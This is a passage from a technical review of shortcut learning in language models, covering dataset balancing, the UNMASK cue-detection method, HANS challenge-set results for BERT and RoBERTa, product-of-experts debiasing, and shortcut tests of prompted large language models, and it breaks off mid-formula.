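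These objections count against treating every correlated word as something a model should ignore. They are weaker against using the rule as a standard for test sets, because the rule limits only how well a feature predicts the label by itself. Eisenstein's balanced reviews satisfy the rule, and a model must still use both the negation and the adjective to label them.

A dataset can balance every word across labels and still contain spurious cues. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, but a model can memorize the four phrases, and having learned that "very good" is positive, it will misjudge "not very good". Balancing pairs of words would remove this cue, but longer phrases raise the same problem.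 Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would leave the model nothing to learn.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance is desirable, because a model trained on perfectly balanced data could not learn the default assumptions people rely on, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy. They make an exception for social stereotypes and agree that balancing can remove some spurious correlations.

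Gardner and colleagues found that editing examples partly removed the correlations between words and labels in one dataset but not in another. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, annotators' edits changed the answer a little under half the time, and almost none of the words in the edited questions correlated significantly with the answer. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews contained about as many correlated words as the originals. Both results fit their calculation that edits remove bias if they change the label half the time, but the calculation assumes that features vary independently, which is unrealistic for language.

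### UNMASK: from candidate patterns to a causal test

Word counts miss cues that involve both sentences in a pair, and a person has to decide which more complex patterns to count. Ravuru and Srivastava's method, UNMASK, uses a language model to choose the patterns and then tests whether a classifier depends on them.

The search on MNLI began with 5,000 training pairs. GPT-4o read them in batches without their labels and proposed surface patterns. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, such as a check for whether the sentences share more than two words. This produced 625 candidates, and removing duplicates left 395. Qwen3-32B then checked whether the code matched the description, and GPT-4o rewrote faulty lines. After this step, 301 patterns remained. Merging patterns that picked out largely the same pairs left 172.

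Ravuru and Srivastava then used a statistical filter to reduce these to ten. They divided the pairs into two parts and kept a pattern only if it raised the odds of some label by a factor of at least 1.5 in both, with a correction for the number of tests. They grouped patterns that tended to occur together and chose the ten best by a score that combined the strength of the association, its reliability and the number of items the pattern covered. Three of the ten are forms of lexical overlap associated with entailment. Six involve negation or words such as "always" and "never" and are associated with contradiction. The last is a hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as its premise, which is associated with neutral.

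Ravuru and Srivastava then tested whether the classifiers used these patterns. For each pattern, GPT-4o rewrote pairs to remove it while keeping the correct label the same. The researchers used code to confirm that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B labeled the new pair without being given the intended label. They concluded that a classifier used the pattern if its probability for the suspect label fell by a statistically significant average of more than three percentage points. By this test, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Removing overlap reduced the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 percentage points.

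The tenth pattern, "always", "all" or "every" in the premise with "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis, had the strongest association with its label, with ten times the odds of contradiction, yet neither model met the criteria for using it. Ravuru and Srivastava cite this as a strong correlation that models ignore, but the evidence is weak. The test had only 27 usable pairs, and the average fall of 7.4 points was close to the 7.9 points for negation in the hypothesis, which counted as a confirmed cue with 421 pairs. They estimate that a test this small had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

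The edits are imperfect too. A human reviewer found that 45 of 50 edited inference pairs had clearly kept their label. Many edits removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect of one pattern may include the effects of others. In the printed example, the rewritten hypothesis is that temples "cannot" take a certain form. The negation check matches "can't" but not "cannot", so it counts the pattern as removed even though the sentence is still negative. Edits like this would tend to make a model's reliance on negation look smaller than it is.

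As a check, Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK to film reviews, where words such as "superb" are real evidence for the label. The filter found ten strongly associated patterns in each of two datasets. BERT depended on none of the 13 patterns that occurred often enough to test. The edits removed particular words but kept each review's sentiment, so a model that recognizes sentiment in other wording should give the same answer.

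They also compared UNMASK with three simpler ways of finding features. In each case they retrained BERT to rely less on the features found. They then tested it on HANS, the challenge set for word matching, and on CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled as toxic or not, where the score is the accuracy for the group the model classifies least accurately.

| Source of the features | HANS (%) | CivilComments, worst group (%) |
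|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 52.4 | 59.0 |
| Ten words with the highest PMI | 60.5 | 64.8 |
| PMI words that passed UNMASK's filter | 60.5 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4o's proposals, unfiltered | 60.5 | 65.1 |
| UNMASK | 63.8 | 71.8 |

UNMASK comes first in both columns, but its lead on HANS is uncertain because Ravuru and Srivastava ran the three simpler methods only once each, and UNMASK's result varied by about four points across three runs. Its lead on CivilComments depends on how the features are used. The table's CivilComments figures come from retraining only the model's last layer on balanced groups. With the retraining method used for HANS, in which a small model learns the cues so that the main model doesn't need to learn them, the PMI words scored 69.3% and UNMASK scored 66.0%.

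### Limits for fine-tuned and large models

BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the same MNLI pairs, but BERT used three cues that RoBERTa did not. This difference could not have been predicted from word counts in the dataset, so a claim about a model requires testing that model.

Researchers usually cannot even count features in the training data of large language models, because most developers do not publish it. OLMo is an exception. Its pre-training text is public, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search it for passages from test items. For closed models, researchers can only look for indirect signs in the model's behavior. Even public text is not enough to compute a z-statistic, because most of it has no task labels. Someone would first have to decide which passages count as examples of inference and what the right answers are.

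Human preference data do have labels, since each response is marked as chosen or rejected. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the search and the filter on RewardBench2, a benchmark for the models that score responses during training. In one subset, responses of more than 300 words had 6.4 times the odds of being rejected. In the safety subset, responses containing an apology had 25.5 times the odds of being chosen. They did not test whether any model uses these patterns, and an apology may be a normal part of a proper refusal.

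## Challenge tests of fine-tuned models

HANS is the founding challenge set for fine-tuned models. Later studies of model size, training length and debiasing use it. McCoy and colleagues call its three rules the lexical overlap heuristic (the hypothesis uses only the premise's words), the subsequence heuristic (the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise) and the constituent heuristic (the hypothesis is a complete clause or phrase of the premise).

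### How the HANS experiment worked

For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates for which the rule gives the right answer and five for which it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template. One overlap template swaps subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". A subsequence template cuts "The managers heard the secretary resigned" down to "The managers heard the secretary". A constituent template pairs "The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author" with "The athletes saw the author".

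They also tried to rule out other reasons for a right or wrong answer. Every noun was a plausible subject or object for the verbs, so a model couldn't reject a hypothesis such as "The book read the student" for being absurd. For templates that depended on a verb's grammar, they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in each construction needed.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. DA compares the words of the two sentences without any information about their order. ESIM reads each sentence in sequence, and SPINN combines phrases according to a parse tree. The fourth, BERT, was the only one with large-scale pre-training. They counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment because the distinction was often unclear in the HANS pairs. Guessing would give 50% in each of the six HANS columns below.

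| Model | MNLI (%) | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models answered "entailment" for nearly every pair in HANS. People find HANS harder than MNLI. The 95 crowdworkers whose answers McCoy and colleagues kept were right 76% of the time on HANS, while crowdworkers in another study were right 92% of the time on MNLI. But the HANS crowdworkers were almost equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so difficulty alone doesn't explain the models' one-sided errors. Three people with training in linguistics scored 97% on HANS.

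### Reruns and random variation

Later reruns of BERT had similar results. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) fine-tuned the smaller version, BERT-base, ten times, with three passes through the training data each time. The models averaged 84% on MNLI and 52% on HANS, and answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the HANS pairs. These figures imply an accuracy of about 97% on entailed pairs and 7% on non-entailed pairs.

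In their 2026 paper on UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava report that ordinary BERT-base scores 52.4% on HANS and 9.5% on the non-entailed overlap pairs. The second figure averages three runs with a standard deviation of 9.8 points, so a single run could give a very different result.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured this variation by fine-tuning the same pre-trained BERT on the same MNLI data 100 times. They changed only the initial weights of the added output layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the items on average. Their accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs of HANS ranged from 5% to 55%, and on the subject-object swap alone it ranged from 0% to 66%.

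We can therefore tell very little from an MNLI score about which of these models relies on word overlap. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the models that do better on the overlap pairs lie in separate "basins" from those that do worse. Basins are regions of weight settings with low loss, separated by settings with higher loss. This suggests that training can settle on at least two solutions that fit MNLI about equally well.

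### Learning from rare counterexamples

Pre-trained models generally do better on HANS than models trained from scratch. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained BERT-base on MNLI with and without pre-training. It scored 62.5% on HANS with pre-training and 49.9% without. RoBERTa-base, which has the same design as BERT-base but was pre-trained on about ten times as much text, scored 74.1%.

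One possible explanation is that pre-training teaches models enough about language to handle patterns missing from the fine-tuning data. Tu and colleagues argue instead that pre-trained models are better at learning from the few counterexamples in that data. They found 727 pairs in MNLI where every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the label is not entailment, which is only 0.2% of the training set. McCoy and colleagues counted 261, presumably because the two teams matched words differently.

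To test their explanation, Tu and colleagues removed increasing numbers of non-entailed training pairs, starting with those that had the most word overlap. As a control, they removed the same number of pairs at random. Random removal left HANS accuracy unchanged, while removing the high-overlap pairs lowered it for every model. With 6.4% of the data removed this way, most of the pre-trained models did little better than guessing, like the models without pre-training. RoBERTa-large did slightly better.

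The control rules out the smaller training set as the cause. However, 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, so many of the removed pairs must have only partial overlap, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the 727. Removing counterexamples gives the models less evidence against the shortcut and also makes overlap a more reliable sign of entailment. Both changes would lower their scores.

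McCoy and colleagues found that 133 of their 261 counterexamples have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". These are less useful than the others because a model could fit them with an extra rule about negation and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

The number of counterexamples a model needs also depends on the task. Tu and colleagues trained the same models to recognize paraphrases, using pairs of questions from Quora. The training set contains 247 pairs with identical words but different meanings. On PAWS, a challenge set of such pairs, pre-trained BERT-base scored 36.1%, while the version without pre-training scored 40.6%. When the researchers trained models on about 12,000 challenge items, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS but reached about 90% on PAWS only with difficulty. PAWS sentences are longer (20.7 words on average,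 against 9.2) and have more complex grammar. So a few hundred counterexamples may be enough to learn a simple pattern but not a complicated one.

### Larger models and longer training

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, compared two sizes of BERT and RoBERTa after one epoch and after six. They used only the overlap part of HANS and report the median of six runs. The last column below is the mean of the two HANS columns.

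| Model | Epochs | MNLI (%) | Entailed (%) | Not entailed (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 50.5 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 59.4 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 75.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 90.6 |
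| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 96.0 |

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on overlap by subtracting accuracy on non-entailed pairs from accuracy on entailed pairs. A model that guessed at random would have a difference of zero, so a small difference does not show that a model can tell the two kinds of pair apart. Longer training cut BERT-base's difference from 93.7 points to 18.5, mostly by making the model more likely to answer "non-entailment". Its accuracy rose 39.9 points on the non-entailed pairs and fell 35.3 on the entailed ones, so its mean accuracy hardly changed. RoBERTa-base gained 67 points on the non-entailed pairs and lost almost nothing on the entailed ones, so it did get better at distinguishing them.

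Training for even longer may help BERT-base too. Tu and colleagues trained it for up to 20 epochs, and its HANS accuracy rose until about the tenth, while its MNLI accuracy leveled off after three. Its loss on high-overlap, non-entailed training pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Min and colleagues also note that training beyond ten epochs significantly improves HANS scores, but give no figures. Researchers who stop training when MNLI accuracy levels off will therefore often stop before the model has learned from these counterexamples.

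To explain the effect of size, Bandel and colleagues tested how well the models predicted words before fine-tuning. The large versions were only 4–8% better than the base versions on ordinary sentences but 15–33% better on improbable ones. They suggest that large models are better at learning rare patterns in general, which would include the counterexamples in MNLI. The result fits that explanation, but it doesn't show that skill with improbable sentences causes the better HANS scores.

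Larger models and longer training don't fully solve the problem. After six epochs on the paraphrase task, RoBERTa-large got only 23.9% of the misleading PAWS pairs right. The high scores on the overlap part of HANS also don't extend to its other parts. Ravuru and Srivastava's RoBERTa-base scored 80.5% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, but 30.2% on the subsequence pairs and 40.7% on the constituent pairs. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025), T5-3B, which has about three billion parameters, scored 78.9% on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning, only about five points more than BERT-large.

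### Lack of ability or lack of evidence?

BERT scored 0% on the subject-object swap in the original experiment, but McCoy and colleagues conclude that it probably had information about who did what to whom, and that MNLI did not make clear how to use it for inference. In the 100 reruns, some models that started from the same pre-trained weights got up to 66% of these pairs right. McCoy and colleagues also cite a finding by Goldberg that pre-trained BERT does well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects.

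They tested this by adding 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to the MNLI training set, an increase of about 8%. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. However, DA reached only 26% on the non-entailed overlap pairs. It lacks the necessary ability because it has no access to word order, and more training data could not make up for that.

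BERT could have reached 100% by memorizing the templates, so McCoy and colleagues repeated the training with some templates held back. BERT got every subject-object swap right without having seen that template in training. But it got none of the non-entailed passives right when those were held back (such as "The senators were helped by the managers" paired with "The senators helped the managers"), and none of the entailed passives right when those were held back instead. In both cases BERT seems to have learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise always goes with whichever label it had in training.

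The training also helped somewhat with sentences unlike those in HANS. On a separate set of comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. BERT's failure on HANS is therefore better evidence of what it learned from MNLI than of what it can learn. But a model that can learn a distinction from suitable examples won't necessarily apply it to every sentence.

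### Product of experts

Product of experts is a debiasing method that tries to stop a model from learning a known cue without adding new training examples. Researchers first train a small "bias-only" model that sees nothing but the suspected cues, such as the amount of word overlap. They then train the main model on the full sentences, but calculate the loss from the two models' combined prediction:

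p(y | x) ∝ p_main(y | x) · p_bias(y | b(x)),

where b(x) lists the cues present in x, and ∝ means that the products are rescaled so that the probabilities of all the labels add up to 1. In a common version, this second stage updates only the main model. After training, the researchers discard the bias-only model and test the main model alone.

The earlier example of 10,000 items and a cue that is right for 9,500 of them shows why this can work. The bias-only model gives a probability of 0.95 to the label the cue suggests. At the start of training, the main model gives each label 0.5, so the combined prediction is also 0.95. Each item that agrees with the cue then pushes the main model toward the cue with a strength of only 0.05, and each counterexample pushes it away with a strength of 0.95. The 9,500 agreeing items and the 500 counterexamples each add up to a push of 475, in opposite directions.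 The net push toward the cue is therefore zero, compared with 4,500 at the start of ordinary training.

All the items still contribute to the signal for the intended rule, which totals 950. This is no stronger than in ordinary training once the model has learned the cue. The method's advantage is that the cue is stored in a model that the researchers discard.

Ravuru and Srivastava used this method with UNMASK's patterns as the cues and raised BERT-base's HANS score by about 11 points. On non-entailed pairs, accuracy rose from 9.5% to 54.3% for overlap, from 1.4% to 15.3% for subsequences and from 5.3% to 29.0% for constituents. The overlap result varied widely, with a standard deviation of 18.9 points across three runs. They write that accuracy on entailed pairs stayed above 97%, but their averages imply a fall from about 99% to 95%. They also repeated their test of how much BERT's predictions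 change when an edit removes a cue. The effect shrank by about half on average, which supports the view that scores improved because BERT relied less on the cues.

The method added no new sentence pairs and did not change the main model's design, so its success shows that ordinary training had left useful evidence in MNLI unused. This fits the theory that an easily learned cue reduces the pressure to learn anything else. But the scores are far below the 100% that BERT reached with extra HANS-like pairs, especially for subsequences and constituents. MNLI has only 72 counterexamples to the subsequence rule and 58 to the constituent rule, so reweighting the existing data may not be enough to teach a model when those rules fail.

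The method usually lowers accuracy on MNLI slightly. In five runs by Korakakis and colleagues, product of experts reduced BERT-base's MNLI score from 84.9% to 83.8%, while its score on a test set from a different distribution rose from 62.4% to 69.7%. Some loss is expected because overlap helps predict the labels of MNLI's test items, but it may be avoidable. Korakakis and colleagues' own method, which mixes the internal representations of typical examples with those of rarer examples that have the same label, scored 84.6% on MNLI and 75.6% on the other test set.

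Product of experts may also help only with the cues that researchers choose. Korakakis and colleagues found that it slightly lowered accuracy on another set of "stress tests" for MNLI models, from 62.9% to 61.9%. They also cite evidence that debiasing methods mainly change a model's output layer and can even strengthen the shortcut features in its internal representations.

### Different rules can fail the same template

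More than one rule can produce a wrong answer to a HANS pair. A model may answer "entailment" for the senators and the artist because the two sentences share all their words. But it may instead rely on other cues from MNLI, where negation in the hypothesis often goes with contradiction, and a hypothesis much longer than its premise often goes with neutral. The non-entailed hypotheses in the HANS templates contain no negation and are never longer than their premises, so a model that answered "entailment" whenever both cues were absent would fail the same pairs without using overlap. Ravuru and Srivastava's edits are better evidence of whether BERT uses overlap, because removing overlap while keeping the correct label reduced its probability for "entailment".

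BERT's results on individual templates also don't match any of the three rules exactly. A model that strictly followed the overlap rule would score 0% on every non-entailed template. In the original experiment, BERT scored 0% on subject-object swaps but 39% on pairs such as the premise "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and the hypothesis "The presidents saw the tourists". It scored 50% when the hypothesis was the clause after a word like "unless", and 0% when it was the main clause of such a sentence. It also did better on the constituent pairs than on the subsequence pairs, although every constituent is a subsequence. McCoy and colleagues suggest that some templates may be harder than others, or that BERT had learned a broad rule with exceptions.

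Correct answers on non-entailed pairs are also ambiguous. When Min and colleagues added a formal representation of each sentence's meaning to BERT's input, the model answered "non-entailment" for 86.6% of the HANS pairs and scored 47% overall. These figures imply that it got about 84% of the non-entailed pairs right but only about 10% of the entailed ones. The model had mostly switched to the opposite answer, so its score on the non-entailed pairs alone would have given the false impression that it had overcome the overlap shortcut.

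## Challenge tests of prompted large language models

BERT learned from MNLI to match words, whereas a prompted large language model has learned from many kinds of text and receives the task in a prompt. If it makes the same mistakes as BERT, it may have learned the shortcut in training, picked up a cue from the prompt, or be biased toward one answer. The first broad test of these models did not distinguish between these causes, but its results help to separate some of them.

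### Shortcut Suite

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced Shortcut Suite, which tests for six suspected shortcuts. Three of its test sets contain pairs from the overlap, subsequence and constituent parts of HANS. The researchers made the other three by altering 3,000 MNLI items. For the negation set, they added a statement such as "and green is not red" to the end of each hypothesis. For the position set, they added a phrase such as "and red is red" five times at the start or end of the premise or hypothesis. For the style set, a program rewrote each premise in biblical English.

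The study tested eight models with four kinds of prompt: an instruction only, an instruction with three solved MNLI examples, and a request to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting), with and without examples. The table below shows the instruction-only scores in percent. The "Entailed" column averages the three HANS sets.

| Model | MNLI | Entailed | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent | Negation | Position | Style |
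|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 96.4 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 | 54.3 | 67.4 | 70.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 82.6 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 | 53.1 | 56.2 | 62.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7 | 65.2 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 | 39.8 | 43.3 | 51.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.7 | 68.8 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 | 52.4 | 53.9 | 52.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.3 | 98.2 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 54.6 | 55.4 | 53.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.1 | 70.1 | 40.0 | 46.4 | 25.4 | 37.7 | 39.3 | 39.6 |
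| Mistral-7B | 49.4 | 53.5 | 96.2 | 73.9 | 75.9 | 38.1 | 40.5 | 43.0 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 40.0 | 79.1 | 41.7 | 25.5 | 14.6 | 32.8 | 34.7 | 33.5 |

GPT-4 did far better on HANS than Ravuru and Srivastava's ordinary fine-tuned BERT, which correctly classified fewer than 10% of the pairs in each of the three non-entailed categories. However, HANS had been public since 2019, so GPT-4 may have been trained on its templates. Other prompted models did no better than BERT. With three examples in the prompt, Llama 2 70B scored 3.6%, 3.1% and 1.6% on the same three categories.

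GPT-4's weak point was the negation set, where its accuracy fell by 31 points, from 85.6% to 54.3%.

### Model size and answer bias

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts when they answer without reasoning step by step. Their HANS figures for Llama 2, averaged over the three sets, support this only in part:

| Prompt | Size | Entailed (%) | Not entailed (%) | Mean (%) |
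|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 7B | 70.1 | 37.3 | 53.7 |
| Instruction only | 13B | 98.2 | 16.3 | 57.3 |
| Instruction only | 70B | 68.8 | 43.1 | 56.0 |
| Three examples | 7B | 58.6 | 56.0 | 57.3 |
| Three examples | 13B | 92.4 | 24.3 | 58.4 |
| Three examples | 70B | 99.8 | 2.8 | 51.3 |
| Step by step, no examples | 7B | 65.8 | 40.7 | 53.3 |
| Step by step, no examples | 13B | 55.4 | 57.7 | 56.5 |
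| Step by step, no examples | 70B | 72.0 | 46.6 | 59.3 |

With three examples in the prompt, accuracy on non-entailed pairs falls steadily as the models get larger, as the claim predicts. With only an instruction, the 13B model does worst and the 70B model does best. Llama 3's results are also mixed. With only an instruction, its 70B version does better than its 8B version on non-entailed overlap pairs (96.8% to 89.2%) but worse on subsequences (39.9% to 48.3%) and constituents (11.1% to 40.1%).

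A model that always answers "entailment" has a mean of 50%, and all nine Llama 2 means lie between 51% and 60%, so none of these models could reliably tell entailed HANS pairs from the others. The large differences in the "Not entailed" column therefore mostly show how often each model answered "entailment". By contrast, the larger version of fine-tuned RoBERTa got more of the non-entailed overlap pairs right without losing accuracy on the entailed ones.

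ChatGLM3-6B had the most extreme result. With three examples, it labeled every entailed HANS pair correctly and every non-entailed pair incorrectly. It also scored only 35.6% on MNLI, where guessing gives 33.3%, so it may have answered "entailment" regardless of the input. Its HANS result is therefore not evidence that it relied on word matching. Llama 2 70B also failed on nearly all non-entailed pairs, but this is better evidence of a shortcut because the model scored 57.8% on MNLI with three examples, which it could not have done by always giving the same answer.

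Answer bias also complicates the finding that step-by-step prompting reduces reliance on shortcuts. Yuan and colleagues point to Llama 2 13B, which gained 40.9 points on non-entailed constituent pairs. But it lost 42.0 points on entailed ones, so it had mainly become less inclined to answer "entailment". Across the eight models, step-by-step prompting without examples changed the mean HANS score by between −3.8 points (Gemini-Pro) and +6.9 points (Mistral-7B). GPT-4's mean stayed at about 90.5% because it gained 14 points on non-entailed constituents and lost 12 on non-entailed subsequences. Llama 3 70B did improve, from 71.0% to 75.1%.

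### Does appended text measure a shortcut or a distraction?

GPT-4 may have lost 31 points on the negation set because it used a shortcut, treating "not" as a sign of contradiction. Alternatively, it may have answered "neutral" because the premise contains no information about whether green is red, or it may have given less weight to the rest of the sentence because of the extra words.

Results from the position set suggest that both a shortcut and distraction lowered accuracy. Phrases such as "red is red" reduced GPT-4's accuracy to 67.4% even though they contain no negation, so irrelevant text is harmful by itself. Yuan and colleagues also give separate scores for each place where they added the phrases. These scores appear to come from step-by-step prompting without examples, since their averages closely match the models' overall position scores under that prompt. GPT-4 scored 81.3% on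 unaltered items and 71.2% when a positive statement was repeated five times at the end of the hypothesis. A single negated statement in the same place reduced its score to 58.3%, a drop more than twice as large.

The direction of the errors is further evidence of a negation shortcut. Such a shortcut should push answers toward "contradiction", and Yuan and colleagues report that GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B gave that answer more often. A model can use a cue without losing accuracy, though. The Llama model's accuracy hardly changed (54.3% before and 54.6% after). It normally leaned toward "entailment", so the push toward "contradiction" may have corrected about as many answers as it spoiled.

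The correct labels are also not entirely certain. In logic, adding a logical truth to a hypothesis does not change whether the premise entails it. But this task depends on what a typical reader would conclude, and a reader might reasonably say that the premise does not support the added statement. One of the six statements, "and history never change", isn't a logical truth. The program that produced the Bible-style premises could also have changed their meaning. Yuan and colleagues report no human scores on the altered items, so people might also give some of the answers counted as errors.

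The same kind of appended negation lowered GPT-4's score by only 2.8 points, from 93.0% to 90.2%, when the task was to judge film reviews. This fits Sun and colleagues' proposal that a cue's effect depends on the task the model recognizes. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the added statement is part of the claim to be judged in natural language inference but is irrelevant to whether a reviewer liked a film.

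### Cues that come from the prompt

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested directly whether GPT-2 and OPT models follow a cue planted in the prompt. They gave the models four solved examples of tasks such as judging film reviews. They added a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut", to the examples with one label, then added the same trigger to test items with a different label. A model that had learned to follow the trigger would get these items wrong.

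OPT-13B scored 96.0% on one set of film reviews with ordinary prompts. When both the examples and the test items contained the trigger, it scored 75.4% with the trigger word and 62.3% with the trigger sentence. Tang and colleagues also ran two control experiments. Putting the trigger only in the examples changed accuracy by less than five points in nearly every case, and putting it only in the test items changed accuracy by less than four. The large losses appeared only when the examples linked the trigger to a label, so distraction is an unlikely explanation.

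Shortcut Suite has no equivalent of this control. If the models use negation as a cue, they learned it in training, and an experimenter can't remove it from the weights as easily as from a prompt.

Tang and colleagues also report that larger models follow planted cues more. The smallest GPT-2 model is weak evidence for this because it scored about 50% before they added any trigger, so it had little skill to lose. The trend is inconsistent among the OPT models. OPT-13B lost more points than the smaller versions on film reviews, but fewer on product reviews with the trigger sentence (34.6, compared with between 49 and 59). When the task was to find a film director's name, a word trigger lowered the score by 15.6 points for OPT-1.3B and 6.6 for OPT-13B.

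The cue can be rare or subtle. In prompts with eight examples, a trigger in one example reduced accuracy more than a trigger in four. Writing style also worked as a cue, and Schoch and Ji (2025) found in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* that models learn from the examples to associate a text's length with its label. In Tang and colleagues' prompts, the trigger and the meaning of the review both fit the examples, so the prompt didn't specify which rule to follow, though people reading it would assume that the meaning matters.

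**Misleading example labels.** The labels of the examples in a prompt can mislead a model even when the test item contains no misleading cue. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) asked models to label short descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks", as "cat" or "dog". When all eight solved examples in the prompt were labeled "cat", six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters got at most 12% of the dog descriptions right. With balanced labels, they got 51% to 86% right. Qwen3-8B fell from 86% to 0%, but got 42% right when one of the eight examples was labeled "dog".

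This is an answer bias rather than a shortcut, because no feature of the description points to "cat". It may even be reasonable, since eight identical labels are evidence that the task is always to answer "cat". Liu argues this can't be the full explanation. When the examples had varied nonsense labels such as "foo", "bar" and "vex", the models put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". They seemed to treat the labels in the examples as a list of permitted answers.

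The models could still recognize a dog. In Llama-3.2-1B, the middle layers still favored the right answer nearly every time, but later layers overrode it. In Pythia-1B, Liu replaced the attention outputs of three layers with those from a run whose examples had correct labels, which restored 98% of the lost probability of "dog". All six models were base models, without instruction tuning. Instruction-tuned models showed the same effect with plain prompts, but the usual chat format reduced the gap to 18 points in one of them.

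**Separating the prompt from the weights.** An error that appears with no examples in the prompt can't come from the examples. GPT-4's loss on the negation set appeared without examples. Llama 2 70B scored 2.8% on non-entailed HANS pairs with three examples in the prompt and 43.1% without any, so the examples may have contributed to its errors. Three examples are too few to establish a correlation between overlap and entailment as reliable as the one in MNLI, but their labels could have shifted the model toward one answer. A random draw of three examples from a balanced set with three labels has only a 22% chance of including every label.

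In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5's accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of examples. With three ordinary MNLI examples in the prompt, its accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs fell from 60.8% to 23.8%, while its accuracy on entailed pairs rose from 65.2% to 93.8%. The mean fell from 63.0% to 58.8%. When the examples came from the shortcut test sets instead, the mean was 72.0%. With these examples, the model did worse than with no examples only on the non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs and improved on all the other shortcut sets, although Yuan and colleagues write that the examples still left it worse off.

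### Fine-tuning and prompting the same model

GPT-4 is a much more capable model than BERT, so the difference between them on HANS doesn't show that prompting is safer than fine-tuning. Early comparisons often had this flaw. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that one compared prompted GPT-3 with fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which has about 500 times fewer parameters.

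Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, tested the same model with the same prompt before and after fine-tuning. The prompt had a blank between the premise and the hypothesis, and RoBERTa-large filled it with "yes", "maybe" or "no". They fine-tuned the model in this format on up to 512 examples per label. They did the same with two other datasets: SNLI, whose challenge set consists of sentence pairs with rearranged words, and the Quora question pairs, whose challenge set is PAWS.

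| Training data and challenge set | Ordinary items, before | Ordinary items, after | Challenge items, before | Challenge items, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI and HANS | 51.1 | 84.3 | 62.6 | 54.8 |
| SNLI and rearranged pairs | 49.7 | 88.1 | 64.7 | 50.1 |
| Quora pairs and PAWS | 35.4 | 82.1 | 51.8 | 29.6 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved the ordinary scores but lowered all three challenge scores. On the overlap part of HANS, median accuracy rose to 100% on entailed pairs and fell below 10% on non-entailed pairs. The base model and the prompt were the same before and after, so the fall must come from what the model learned in fine-tuning and not from the prompt's wording.

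To test whether fine-tuning had overwritten something useful, Utama and colleagues added a penalty for moving the weights away from their pre-trained values:

(λ/2) Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

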